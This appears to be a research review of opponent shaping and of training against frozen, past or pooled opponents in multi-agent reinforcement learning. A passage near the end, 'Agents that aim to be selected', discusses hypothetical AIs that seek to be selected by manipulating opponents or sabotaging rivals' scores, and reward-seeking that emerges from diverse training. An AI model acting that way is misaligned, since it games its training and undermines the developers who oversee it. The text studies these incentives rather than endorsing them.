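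In chicken and the stag hunt, the shaper only needs to commit to one action. If it always goes straight in chicken, the co-player does best to swerve, which gives the shaper its maximum payoff of 3. The outcomes in both games are stable because the co-player is already best-responding.

Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the co-player's starting policy by changing the letters that stood for the two actions, since the model picks some letters more often than others. With the letters they chose, the co-player initially took the first action about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Shapers scored between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma, between 0.96 and 0.99 in matching pennies, and between 2.95 and 3.00 in chicken. They had to encourage initially less cooperative co-players for longer before they could exploit them. The researchers trained a new shaper for each of these co-players, so the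 results do not show that a single shaper could handle a mixed population. When the prompt gave the payoffs in a table, the shaper's score in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the co-player's rose to 0.53.

In a control experiment, one of two naive learners received a running count of outcomes within the current episode. Both still ended at 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so extra information about the episode does not explain the shaper's success. Unlike the learner with the count, the shaper remembers earlier episodes and its reward covers the whole trial. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

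### What a shaper needs to observe

Khan and colleagues tested the role of memory by stopping the co-player's updates after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, which had not happened in SHAPER's training. SHAPER switched to exploiting the fixed policy and averaged −0.8, while a version without memory across episodes did not adapt and averaged −1.25. A shaper with memory can thus detect that its opponent is frozen and stop giving up reward to influence it.

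The −0.8 score is well below the −0.1 that SHAPER earned against a co-player that kept learning, although the two scores come from separate tests. The −0.8 may involve very little shaping, because with the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, an agent that always defects against a frozen co-player choosing at random would average −1 without influencing anyone.

Memory across episodes matters less when episodes are long. In matching pennies with two-round episodes, SHAPER averaged 0.5 when it kept its memory between episodes and 0.0 when the researchers erased it. With 100-round episodes, it averaged 0.5 either way, because it could work out the co-player's current policy within a single episode. Erasing an agent's memory between episodes would therefore do little to protect co-players in long games.

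Another difficulty is that a co-player usually updates on many parallel games at once, while the shaper's memory in each game covers only that game. If defection happened to pay in one game and failed in nine others, a shaper that remembered only the first would predict the wrong update. SHAPER can correct for this by averaging its memory across the batch. If $h_i$ is the memory in game $i$ and there are $B$ games, each memory becomes

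$$h_i\leftarrow\lambda\,\frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}h_j+(1-\lambda)\,h_i .$$

With $\lambda=0.5$ and ten games, a memory keeps 55% of its weight on its own game and puts 5% on each of the others.

In tests, averaging sped up training for M-FOS, an older method, in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did not help M-FOS in matching pennies or SHAPER in either game. Khan and colleagues suggest that SHAPER's memory already captures enough information, and that the parallel games were too similar for averaging to add much.

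The parallel games in SHAPER's averaging are all between the same shaper and co-player, so the shaper still supplies all of the co-player's experience. This averaging is unrelated to fictitious play or to dilution in a population. In a population, a co-player would also learn from games that the shaper doesn't observe, which would make its updates harder to predict. No test of SHAPER's averaging covers that case.

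### Frozen opponents that adapt within an episode

An agent can exploit a frozen co-player's ability to react within an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network against random fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. The network learned to identify its opponent's strategy and respond well within the 100-round episode. They then froze the network and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen network, drawing it into cooperation while taking the larger share of the reward. Ordinary per-episode training rewards this extortion because the frozen network responds to it within the same episode.

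Weis and colleagues also varied the mix of training opponents. Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, while those that played half their episodes against learners and half against random fixed strategies ended up cooperating. When the researchers told the agents whom they were facing, cooperation collapsed.

They argue that unfamiliar fixed opponents force an agent to adapt within the episode, which makes it vulnerable to extortion. When two such agents meet, each tries to extort the other, and this mutual pressure pushes both toward cooperation. Adding frozen opponents seems to have increased the agents' influence over one another. However, these opponents were random strategies, and a pool of an agent's own checkpoints would probably be much less varied, giving the agent less reason to adapt.

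### Three, four and five players

*Leading the Pack* is an early test of whether shaping weakens in larger groups. It extends SHAPER to three, four and five players in each of four games. Each trial has 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds, and the results cover five random seeds.

Groups with one shaper among naive learners generally earned more in total than groups of only naive learners, but this advantage shrank as the number of players grew. The shaper exploited its co-players in all the three-player games but had mixed success in larger groups. The paper suggests that shaping may not perform well in the limit of many players.

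That would fit the $1/N$ estimate, but the games also change as players join:

- **Tragedy of the commons.** Cooperating costs 3, and everybody receives 5 if enough players cooperate. The number needed is two of three players, three of four, or three of five. Players choosing at random would reach it 50%, 31% and 50% of the time respectively, so the five-player game is easier to solve by chance than the four-player one.
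- **Stag hunt.** Once enough players are hunting, one more hunter adds 6 points for the group to share equally but pays a cost of 3. The extra hunter's own net loss is 1 point with three players, 1.5 with four and 1.8 with five. Free-riding therefore becomes more tempting in larger groups.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Defecting always gains 1 point, and each cooperating co-player is worth 2. The most a shaper can gain from its co-players' cooperation rises from 4 points per round with three players to 8 with five.

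The main measure is also the group's total reward, which is a poor guide to influence. A shaper that exploited everyone could have a lot of influence and still leave the total low.

More importantly, all the agents in *Leading the Pack* play in the same game. The shaper meets every co-player in every round, and each of its actions enters all their training data, so its influence isn't diluted as it would be under random matching. But the shaper has only one action per round, so it cannot reward one co-player for cooperating while punishing another for defecting. Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer's theorem relies on a similar restriction. The decline in *Leading the Pack* is therefore weak evidence about how much a large pool of opponents would dilute an agent's influence.

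The paper also varies the number of shapers. In the prisoner's dilemma, total reward was highest when about a third of the players were shapers, and it fell when shapers became a majority and overexploited the remaining learners. In a game where only one player needs to cooperate, adding shapers helped. In the commons game, two shapers in a group of three coordinated, with one cooperating and the other defecting, but shapers in larger groups failed to coordinate.

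### Advantage Alignment

A newer method has produced good results with more agents. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, avoid both long trials and LOLA's simulated learning step by changing how an agent scores its own actions. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than the agent's average in that situation. If $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ are the advantages of the agent and its opponent at step $t$, the agent trains on

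$$A^*_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts over steps within the episode and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose $\beta\gamma=0.5$, and an action would gain the agent 0.5 and lose its opponent 1. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, meaning the game has gone well for it, the action's score is $0.5-1=-0.5$, and the agent becomes less likely to take it. If they add up to −2, the score is $0.5+1=1.5$. The agent therefore learns to treat its opponent well when the game has gone well for the agent so far. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained policy resembles tit-for-tat.

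Duque and colleagues derive the rule by assuming that the opponent keeps learning to maximise its reward. The formula includes no test of this assumption, so the extra term, like the reciprocal reward described earlier, would still apply against a frozen opponent.

They tested the method in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game in which apples grow back only if the players leave some nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two agents that overharvest. The copies scored 1.63 on a scale where a random agent gets 0, while the best alternative scored 0.94. This result is for the best of ten training runs. All policies were fixed during the test, so the result shows that the trained agents can cooperate and cope with exploiters, but it gives little evidence about their influence over co-players that are still learning.

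*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies Advantage Alignment to a simulation in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The researchers multiplied the effectiveness of climate spending by 70 to make the simulation a clear social dilemma. They then increased the number of companies and investors while holding total starting capital constant. Agents trained to maximise everybody's summed reward failed to find the best joint outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment kept total wealth high in groups of up to ten.

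This is evidence against a simple rule that shaping methods fail as groups grow, but it doesn't test whether an agent's influence is diluted among separate learners. All the companies share one set of parameters and all the investors share another, so a run with ten agents trains only two policies.

Part of the gain also seems to come from a built-in preference for cooperation. Early in training, the agent's estimates of future reward lag behind its improving play, so its past advantages tend to be positive. If their discounted sum averages $b$, the extra term includes $\beta\gamma b$ times the other agents' advantages. At $\beta\gamma b=1$, this part of the rule matches training on summed rewards. The preference fades as the estimates catch up, but by then it may have moved the agents away from mutual defection.

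*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses Advantage Alignment to train language models, partly because it needs less computation than other shaping methods. This lower computation could make experiments with many separately trained models more practical.

### A comparison that would separate the practices

None of these experiments trains the same shaper against live, frozen and pooled opponents. Khan and colleagues come closest with the co-player that stops learning after two episodes, but they did not train a separate shaper for that condition. A more direct comparison would use one two-player game throughout, so that its difficulty stays the same, and train a new shaper in each of five conditions:

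- **Live.** The co-player updates after every episode against the shaper.
- **Frozen.** The co-player never updates.
- **Replayed.** The shaper faces a sequence of checkpoints saved during another agent's live run. Its opponents change over time just as they would in live training, but nothing it does affects them.
- **Pooled.** The co-player trains against the current shaper in separate games, while the shaper's scored games are against random draws from the co-player's last $K$ checkpoints. The shaper cannot tell the two kinds of game apart.
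- **Population.** The shaper meets one of $N$ co-players at random in each episode, and the co-players also train against one another.

A shaper might do well against a changing opponent just by tracking the changes. The replayed condition tests for this, because the difference between the live and replayed scores would measure how much the shaper gains from causing the changes. In every condition, the researchers should also train an agent on single-episode reward, to measure how much reward the shaper gives up early in a trial and how much it recovers later.

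Trials would need to range in length from a few episodes to several hundred, because using only short trials would make large pools look safe. Co-players should also get the same amount of training in each condition, since slower learning alone could make members of a large population look harder to influence.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the language-model shaper scored 2.96 points per round more than two naive learners score against each other. If the $1/N$ estimate held, this gain would fall to about 0.3 with ten co-players, before subtracting what the shaper gives up. A much larger gain with ten co-players would suggest that they recognise the shaper or pass its influence on to one another.

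## Experiments on rotating learners and selecting among them

Krueger and colleagues studied learners that, unlike most of the shapers above, received credit only for immediate reward. They tested whether selecting among many such learners would still produce investment in the future. They also tested *context swapping*, a barrier that rotates learners through copies of an environment so that none stays to benefit from its own investment. The learners influence their environment instead of a co-learner, but the incentive has the same structure.

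### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

In the main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous action, which it cannot observe. Its reward on each step is:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point on the next step. An agent that always cooperates therefore gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. But the discount factor is zero, so each step is in effect a separate episode, and an agent that optimises as instructed will defect. An agent fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve later conditions.

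The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely, adjusts this number after each step.

A companion test uses supervised learning. A model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step and so easy to predict. Predicting above 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later.

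Plain learners passed both tests, almost never sacrificing present performance for future performance.

### Adding selection

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Every $T$ steps, an outer loop ranked the learners by their result on the last step alone. It replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly altered the learning rates. The reward and the learners' own update rule stayed the same, but many learners now failed. Failures were more common in larger populations (the researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners) and with shorter intervals between selections.

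The failures at $T=1$ are surprising, because the outer loop then sees only one step's reward, and defecting always pays more on any single step. The explanation is that a learner's previous action came from nearly the same policy as its current one. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability $p$, and whoever acted last in the same copy of the environment cooperated with probability $q$. The learner's expected reward is

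$$q-\frac p2-\frac12 .$$

If the same learner acted last, $q=p$ and the reward is $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$. Learners that cooperate more tend to score higher, so the outer loop copies them.

A longer horizon can also produce cooperation. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the last $T$ steps. Learners cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1. Scoring agents on a single episode would remove this longer horizon, but an agent's score could still reflect conditions it created earlier.

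### Q-learning without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a learner even without selection. Q-learning estimates the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this test, the estimates were averages of past rewards. If the previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would defect.

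But an agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2. An occasional defection after cooperation earns 1/2 and raises the agent's estimate for defecting. If that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row, which lowers the estimate until it goes back to cooperating.

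In three of five runs shown by Krueger and colleagues, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Across 30 runs, 10 failed, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, the failures depended on a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the agent one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its first "previous action" to cooperate. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. A discount factor of zero therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but the result gives little reason to think such failures are common.

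### Rotating the learners

Context swapping trains $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and, after every step, moves each learner to another copy in a fixed rotation. If $N$ is larger than the selection interval, no learner visits the same copy twice between selections. A learner that cooperates still gives up half a point, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. In the formula above, $q$ now belongs to another learner, so raising $p$ only lowers the learner's own reward.

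The outer loop ranks learners against one another, so a cooperator that helps the next occupant also lowers its own rank. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. Suppose the outer loop replaces the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest after every step, and the learners do not otherwise update. The table continues their example, with and without rotation.

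| Learners set to cooperate after step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each learner stays in its own copy | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Learners rotate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With or without rotation, the new defector earns 1/2 on the first step and the outer loop copies it. Without rotation, the defectors soon face their own past defections and score −1/2, so the cooperators replace them. With rotation, a defector that follows a cooperator earns 1/2, the highest reward available, and a cooperator that follows a defector gets −1, the lowest, so defection spreads to everyone.

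Swapping brought failures close to the level of plain learners in both tests, and every Q-learning run passed. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No learner in that population could return to a copy before the next selection, so a quick return does not explain the exception. Chance may have played a part, because the outer loop replaces two of the ten learners after every step based on one noisy reward. The whole population could therefore soon descend from a learner that happened to cooperate often.

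### Where swapping failed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and user types that like what they see visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. It can improve its accuracy by driving some users away, as in the earlier example, or by changing users' interests.

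With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, population-based training raised accuracy faster than plain training, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, only one type of user typically remained. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%. At low accuracy, population-based training caused less change than plain training.

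Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it hampered learning when the researchers used it without selection. All 20 copies started with the same users, but their audiences diverged during training, and good recommendations for one audience could be poor for another. The researchers concluded that swapping was unsuitable for this environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every copy has the same rules and only two possible states, so a learner can move between copies without adapting.

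### Why population size works in two directions

A large population can dilute an agent's influence over any one partner. But Krueger and colleagues expected more failures in larger populations because, with more learners, an exceptional non-myopic one is more likely to appear, and selection then spreads it.

In their experiments, population size strongly affects whether any learner starts out highly cooperative. They drew each learner's initial parameter from a standard normal distribution, so each had about a 1.4% chance of initially cooperating more than 90% of the time. A population of ten has about a 13% chance of including at least one such learner, and a population of 100 has a 76% chance. A population of 1,000 would have about 14 of them. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes the related point that, in reinforcement learning generally, a trait that correlates with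 reward becomes more common even if the reward function ignores it, but only if some of the sampled behaviour displays the trait.

Selection also has to act before the learners' own updates remove the trait. A rough calculation from the REINFORCE rule suggests that a learner starting at 90% cooperation takes about 2,700 steps to fall to 50% at the lowest initial learning rate in the experiments, 0.01, and about 27 steps at the highest, 1.0. Selection after every step could therefore act about 2,700 times before the slowest learner fell to 50%, while selection every 100 steps could act about 27 times. Selection may also favour low learning rates, since they preserve cooperation for longer.

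These experiments do not include the diluting effect of a large population. Without swapping, each learner had a private copy of the environment and kept all the benefit of its investment, no matter how many other learners there were.

In a population with random matching, the benefit of steering co-learners would spread to the agent's rivals. In a game from Fudenberg and Kreps, a row player gives up one point per game to steer column players toward a choice worth two points to it. If $N$ row players share the same column players, who respond in proportion to their experience, every row player gains $2/N$ per game, but only the one doing the steering loses a point. It therefore scores one point below its rivals at any population size, and selection works against it. Adding learners increases the number of steering policies that selection can act on, but doesn't make selection favor them.

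This protection depends on rivals sharing the benefit equally. If co-players recognise the agent and respond only to its own past behaviour, or if the agent always meets the same partners, the agent keeps most of the benefit. Selection is then more likely to produce a policy that profits from influence when the population is larger. The protection also disappears if a designer trains several populations and keeps the one with the highest total score. Together, the row players gain two points for every point the steering player gives up, so populations that contain such a player would tend to score highest.

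### Checkpoint pools and leagues

Krueger and colleagues did not test checkpoint pools or leagues, so applying their results to these systems involves some inference. The result that seems most likely to carry over is that it matters who created the conditions in which an agent is scored. If a learner follows itself or an identical copy in a share $r$ of its turns, and unrelated learners in the rest, then raising its probability of cooperating by a small amount changes its expected reward by $r-\tfrac12$ times that amount. Selection therefore favours cooperating if $r$ is above one half. More generally, if cooperating lowers the learner's own reward by $c$ and raises the reward of whoever comes next by $b$, selection favours it when $r>c/b$.

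A pool of an agent's own past policies has $r$ close to 1, because the agent or its ancestors produced every opponent. Population-based training that gave each learner such a pool could therefore select for policies that leave behind convenient opponents, even though every opponent is frozen. If $N$ unrelated learners contributed equally to a shared pool, $r$ would be about $1/N$. But copying successful learners would make the contributors more alike, so the effective number of unrelated contributors could be much smaller than the number of learners in the league.

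A designer could also choose which learners to copy by testing them all against the same frozen opponents, which none of them had influenced. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the equivalent would be for the outer loop to score every learner from the same previous action. Defecting would then earn half a point more than cooperating, whatever the previous action was, and selection would no longer favour cooperation.

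The test probably makes swapping look more effective than it would be among co-learners. In the test, an investment lasts only one step, so the next occupant gets the whole benefit. A change to a co-learner may last for many episodes, and an agent rotating through ten co-learners would meet the changed one again every tenth episode. Co-learners can also diverge, as the news audiences did, which would make rotation harder for the agent and could reduce its skill.

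If a developer ranks agents against one another, rotation can add an incentive for an agent to leave a co-learner in a worse state for the rival that plays it next. This matters most in a small population, where lowering one rival's score is more likely to save the agent from replacement. A permanently frozen opponent removes both this incentive and the incentive to invest.

### Agents that aim to be selected

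In the original tests, selection had to find cooperative policies by trial and error, because a policy with one parameter cannot reason about the future. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* applies the prisoner's dilemma test to language models. A language model that understood the rules might cooperate to get later rewards, even if no outer loop had selected for cooperation.

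Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers AIs that aim to be selected rather than to earn reward in the current episode. In population-based training, such an agent would have a reason to influence its opponents or environment before the outer loop ranks the learners. Context swapping would make this harder, but an agent that knew the rotation schedule might still find ways to lower its rivals' scores.

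Training against varied opponents might itself favour agents of this kind. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity allows reward-seeking to dominate even if it was initially very rare. If variety among opponents has the same effect as variety among tasks, which the model does not establish, rotating an agent through many partners could favour a general habit of working out what brings reward. An agent with that habit would be more likely to notice when influencing a partner would increase its reward.

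Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to compare how fast investment in future partners spreads when a population trains against one opponent, a pool of checkpoints or a rotating set of co-learners.

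## What past and frozen opponents do to the quality of game-playing agents

Even a practice that completely closed the cross-episode channel would be unattractive if it produced much weaker agents. In competitive games, training against one permanent opponent seems to do so, but training against a pool that keeps gaining new checkpoints usually produces agents at least as good as training against the latest copy alone. The experiments behind these findings measured skill and exploitability, but not how much an agent influenced its co-learners.

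### Overfitting and cycling in rock-paper-scissors

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent can *overfit*, learning to beat that opponent in ways that fail against others. Suppose a frozen opponent plays rock 34% of the time, and paper and scissors 33% each. The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns 0.01 points per game, so the agent will learn to do this if it trains for long enough. Another opponent could then win every game by playing scissors, so the agent has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, although its training opponent had an exploitability of only 0.01.

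Training only against the latest copy can instead lead to cycling, even if the agent learns in small steps rather than jumping to the best response each time. Let $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ be the agent's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors. Against a copy of itself, the three actions earn $x_S-x_P$, $x_R-x_S$ and $x_P-x_R$. If the agent learns by multiplicative weights in very small steps, the logarithm of each probability changes at a rate equal to that action's payoff. The three payoffs add up to zero, so

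$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_Rx_Px_S)=0 .$$

The product of the probabilities is highest at the even mix, so an agent that starts anywhere else never reaches it. If it starts with 50% rock and 25% each of the others, it moves to 50% paper, then to 50% scissors, then back to 50% rock. Throughout the cycle, a best-responding opponent could win about 0.13 to 0.26 points per game. With larger steps, the product shrinks at each update, and the agent drifts toward playing one action almost exclusively before switching to the next.

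Qin and colleagues explain that training a neural network to beat a new opponent can also erase what it learned about old ones, because gradient descent updates all of the network's weights.

Training against a pool of past policies removes the incentive to cycle, but it doesn't move the agent's current policy toward an even mix of actions. Over a full cycle, the agent in the example plays each action a third of the time. Every action earns 0 against that mix, so the agent has no incentive to change its policy. The guarantee for fictitious play covers only the average policy, so a developer who keeps only the final network does not benefit from it.

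### Fixed, latest and pooled opponents compared

*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tests all three choices of opponent with the same learning algorithm. Three simulated drones with nets chase a fourth. One team of pursuers trained only against a scripted evader that flies away from them, and another trained only against the latest version of a learning evader. A third team played half its episodes against the latest evader and half against evaders drawn from a growing pool by prioritised sampling. The table shows how often each team caught various evaders within ten seconds without crashing, over 10,000 episodes per pairing.

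| Evader in the test | Pursuers trained on the script | Pursuers trained on the latest evader | Pursuers trained on a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 65.2% | 69.3% | 88.1% |
| Trained against scripted pursuers | 43.9% | 62.5% | 91.3% |
| Trained against the latest pursuers | 23.0% | 50.9% | 93.3% |
| Trained against a pool of pursuers | 3.5% | 22.5% | 88.4% |

The team trained on the script did badly against agile evaders, mostly because its pursuers crashed. Against the evader in the last row, they crashed in 84% of episodes. The script-trained team also did worse than the pool-trained team against the scripted evader, its only training opponent. Overfitting alone would not explain that. Perhaps a simple opponent gave the pursuers too little reason to learn difficult manoeuvres.

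The pool-trained pursuers had practised against the evader in the last row or its predecessors, so their 88.4% may overstate how well they would do against a new opponent. The evader in the row above is a better test, and the pool-trained pursuers caught it 93.3% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the pursuers that had trained alongside it.

The full system ran for 10 billion simulation steps, split equally between the two sides, and took about five and a half hours on a single graphics card. The two sides took turns training, so both learning teams always faced frozen opponents. The comparison therefore shows the value of varied opponents over the latest one, but provides little evidence on how frozen opponents compare with live ones.

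*FootsiesGym* comes closer to answering that question. It compares four training methods in a simple fighting game, with five runs per method and 25 million steps per run. Three use only live self-play, while the fourth also trains against past snapshots, using prioritised sampling from a pool.

The comparison between the pool and one of the live methods is especially clean because the two differ only in their opponents. Both use PPO, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy toward better actions while limiting the size of each update. They also use the same network, learning rates and *entropy bonus*, an extra reward that keeps the policy's choices random and falls to zero during training.

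On average, the pool-trained agents outperformed all three other kinds, over 2,400 games per pairing. But they were not measurably harder to exploit than the PPO agents. To estimate how exploitable each final policy was, the researchers froze it and trained three new opponents to beat it. The pool-trained policies drew more often against these opponents than the others did, but the difference from PPO was not statistically significant. With only five runs per method, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers had also tuned all four methods only lightly.

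Training against past opponents therefore improved results against other agents without clearly making the agent more robust. It required only storage for 16 snapshots and some extra games to estimate win rates. Measuring exploitability took much more computation, since it took 60 training runs to test the original 20.

*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* trains its agents only against frozen past selves, after a short initial phase in some games. The final agents won or drew more than half their games against every saved checkpoint, so they had not forgotten how to play against earlier versions. In the boxing game, where the newest checkpoint made up 30% of the opposition instead of 60%, the final agent beat each earlier checkpoint more than 80% of the time. This doesn't show that a smaller share works better, because the games differ in many other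 ways. The experiments also include no agent that trained against a live copy.

This system also shows that a large pool of opponents on disk may provide only a few different ones at a time, because memory is limited. It runs 4,096 matches in parallel, and loading a separate opponent for each would take too much memory on the graphics card. Groups of matches therefore share opponents, with ten in use for most games and only four for air hockey.

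### Stability without past opponents

Developers adopted pools largely because they expected plain self-play to cycle. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested whether that expectation holds for well-tuned agents. They used five two-player zero-sum games: a version of liar's dice, and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. These games have millions of distinct decision points but are small enough for the researchers to compute exploitability exactly. An exploitability of 1 means that a best-responding opponent always wins.

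They compared seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, PPO and two relatives, trained in live self-play. Among the others, neural fictitious self-play learns best responses to an approximate average of past play, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a form of double oracle, repeatedly trains a new policy against an equilibrium mixture of the policies in its pool. The researchers tried 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. In total, the 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each took over 345,000 CPU hours, or about 49 per run.

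The policy-gradient methods did best overall. Neural fictitious self-play usually did worse, though it matched or approached them in a few cases. PSRO did badly in most of the games. In the hidden-move version of tic-tac-toe, half of PSRO's settings ended with an exploitability of at least 0.99, and only a tenth got below 0.79. One of the policy-gradient methods reached about 0.14 there.

Part of PSRO's problem is that each policy added to the pool requires its own round of reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained each new policy for up to 20 times as long, the results got worse. With a fixed budget of 10 million steps, longer training for each policy means fewer policies.

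Averaging is also slow in itself. Rudolph and colleagues ran fictitious play with exact best responses and no neural networks. After 512 iterations in three of the games, it was between 6 and 18 times as exploitable as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method that reduces regret separately at each decision point. Both methods had essentially solved a fourth game by then.

The policy-gradient methods depended on a large entropy bonus. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. The rock-paper-scissors example shows how the bonus can stop cycling. If it has strength $\alpha$, the product of the three probabilities no longer stays constant:

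$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(x_Rx_Px_S)=\alpha\Bigl(3\sum_i x_i\ln x_i-\sum_i\ln x_i\Bigr)\ge 0 .$$

The right side is zero only when the three probabilities are equal, so the agent spirals in to the even mix while still playing against its latest copy. In games where the best mix is uneven, the bonus pulls the agent somewhat away from that mix, which is one reason to reduce the bonus late in training.

The bonus may also make it harder to learn one powerful attack in the fighting game, which requires the player to hold a button for 15 consecutive steps, then release it while moving. A policy that chooses at random does this about 0.001% of the time. None of the four methods in *FootsiesGym* learned to use the attack consistently, and the method with a pool did no better than the others. The researchers suspect that more randomness would make the attack even harder to learn.

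Rudolph and colleagues' results reflect more than the choice of opponent, because neural fictitious self-play and PSRO used a different kind of reinforcement learning from the policy-gradient methods. The study also tested only the original versions of those two algorithms, although dozens of variants exist, and four of its five games are quite similar. Still, the results weaken the usual argument for pools. A developer who only wants stable training may be able to get it from an entropy bonus, which leaves the opponent live and the cross-episode channel open.

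*FootsiesGym* also tests EMAgnet, which trains against the live copy but pulls the policy toward a slow-moving average of its own earlier weights. Its agents beat both versions of PPO in direct play, yet opponents trained to exploit them did better than those trained against any other method. EMAgnet also started with a learning rate ten times as high as the other methods, so the averaging may not explain either result. Still, the results show that an agent can win more games against its peers and be easier to exploit, so win rates alone are a poor measure of quality.

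To vary the opponents, Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, train a population of agents that are all learning simultaneously, each against whichever current member is hardest for it. In their experiments, which included grid-world soccer, the board game Gomoku and simulated sumo wrestling, this method needed less experience per agent than training against the latest, best or randomly chosen past opponent. The per-agent figure understates the total experience needed, though, because the method trains the whole population. It also plays every pair of agents against each other to find the hardest opponents, so doubling the population quadruples the number of pairings.

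### How far back a pool should reach

A wider window of past checkpoints dilutes the influence of any one of them, but it also brings in weaker opponents. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* shows in an early comparison that the effect on skill depends on the game. The researchers trained simulated sumo wrestlers with four different windows, then had the four resulting agents fight one another. They did this for both a two-legged humanoid body and a four-legged "ant". The table gives each agent's average win rate against the other three. Many matches were draws.

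| Opponents drawn from | Humanoid | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Most recent fifth of training | 40% | 36% |
| Most recent half | 63% | 36% |
| Whole history | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent gave the worst result for both the humanoid and the ant. The humanoid did best against versions from the most recent half of training, and the ant did best against versions from the whole history. The researchers suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over, so its opponent learns nothing from early checkpoints. An untrained ant stays on its feet and is still a useful opponent in a small ring.

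These win rates are averages over policies saved at 30 points in training, with 800 matches for each comparison, so luck in individual matches had little effect. But the researchers trained only one agent for each window and body. Differences of a few percentage points could come from the random seed, though the humanoid's gain from 25% to 63% is probably too large for that.

To dilute an agent's influence, a designer might have widened the window from half the history to all of it. This would have improved the ant but removed much of the pool's benefit for the humanoid.

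Past versions can also offer too little variety if they all descend from one policy. In the same study, agents that trained for a long time played well against the opponent they trained with but generalised poorly to opponents from other runs. Training three policies together, with opponents drawn from all three and their past versions, produced a better humanoid than training one policy alone. It made little difference for the ant, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

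Qin and colleagues found that training against a pool of opponents clearly helped in one game and hardly at all in another. In a treasure hunt on a small grid, agents that trained against a growing pool became harder to exploit over time, while the results of agents that trained only against the current opponent fluctuated. In a simplified real-time strategy game, both kinds of agent sometimes got worse against the same scripted opponents as training continued. A rival that played both kinds beat the plain self-play agent in 51.9% of games and the pool-trained agent in 52.2%.

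The competing method, Qin and colleagues' own, stores a separate frozen network for each stage of training and learns which one to use in each situation. It mostly avoided the drops against scripted opponents. It also trained against a pool of past opponents, so the result suggests that a pool prevents forgetting better when the agent's own network also preserves old skills.

The number of games needed to compare pool members can also grow quickly. In the study, the researchers used 10,000 games to estimate the result of each pairing for PSRO, so ten policies on each side would require a million games. In the strategy game, these estimates took so long that the researchers did not complete the PSRO comparison.

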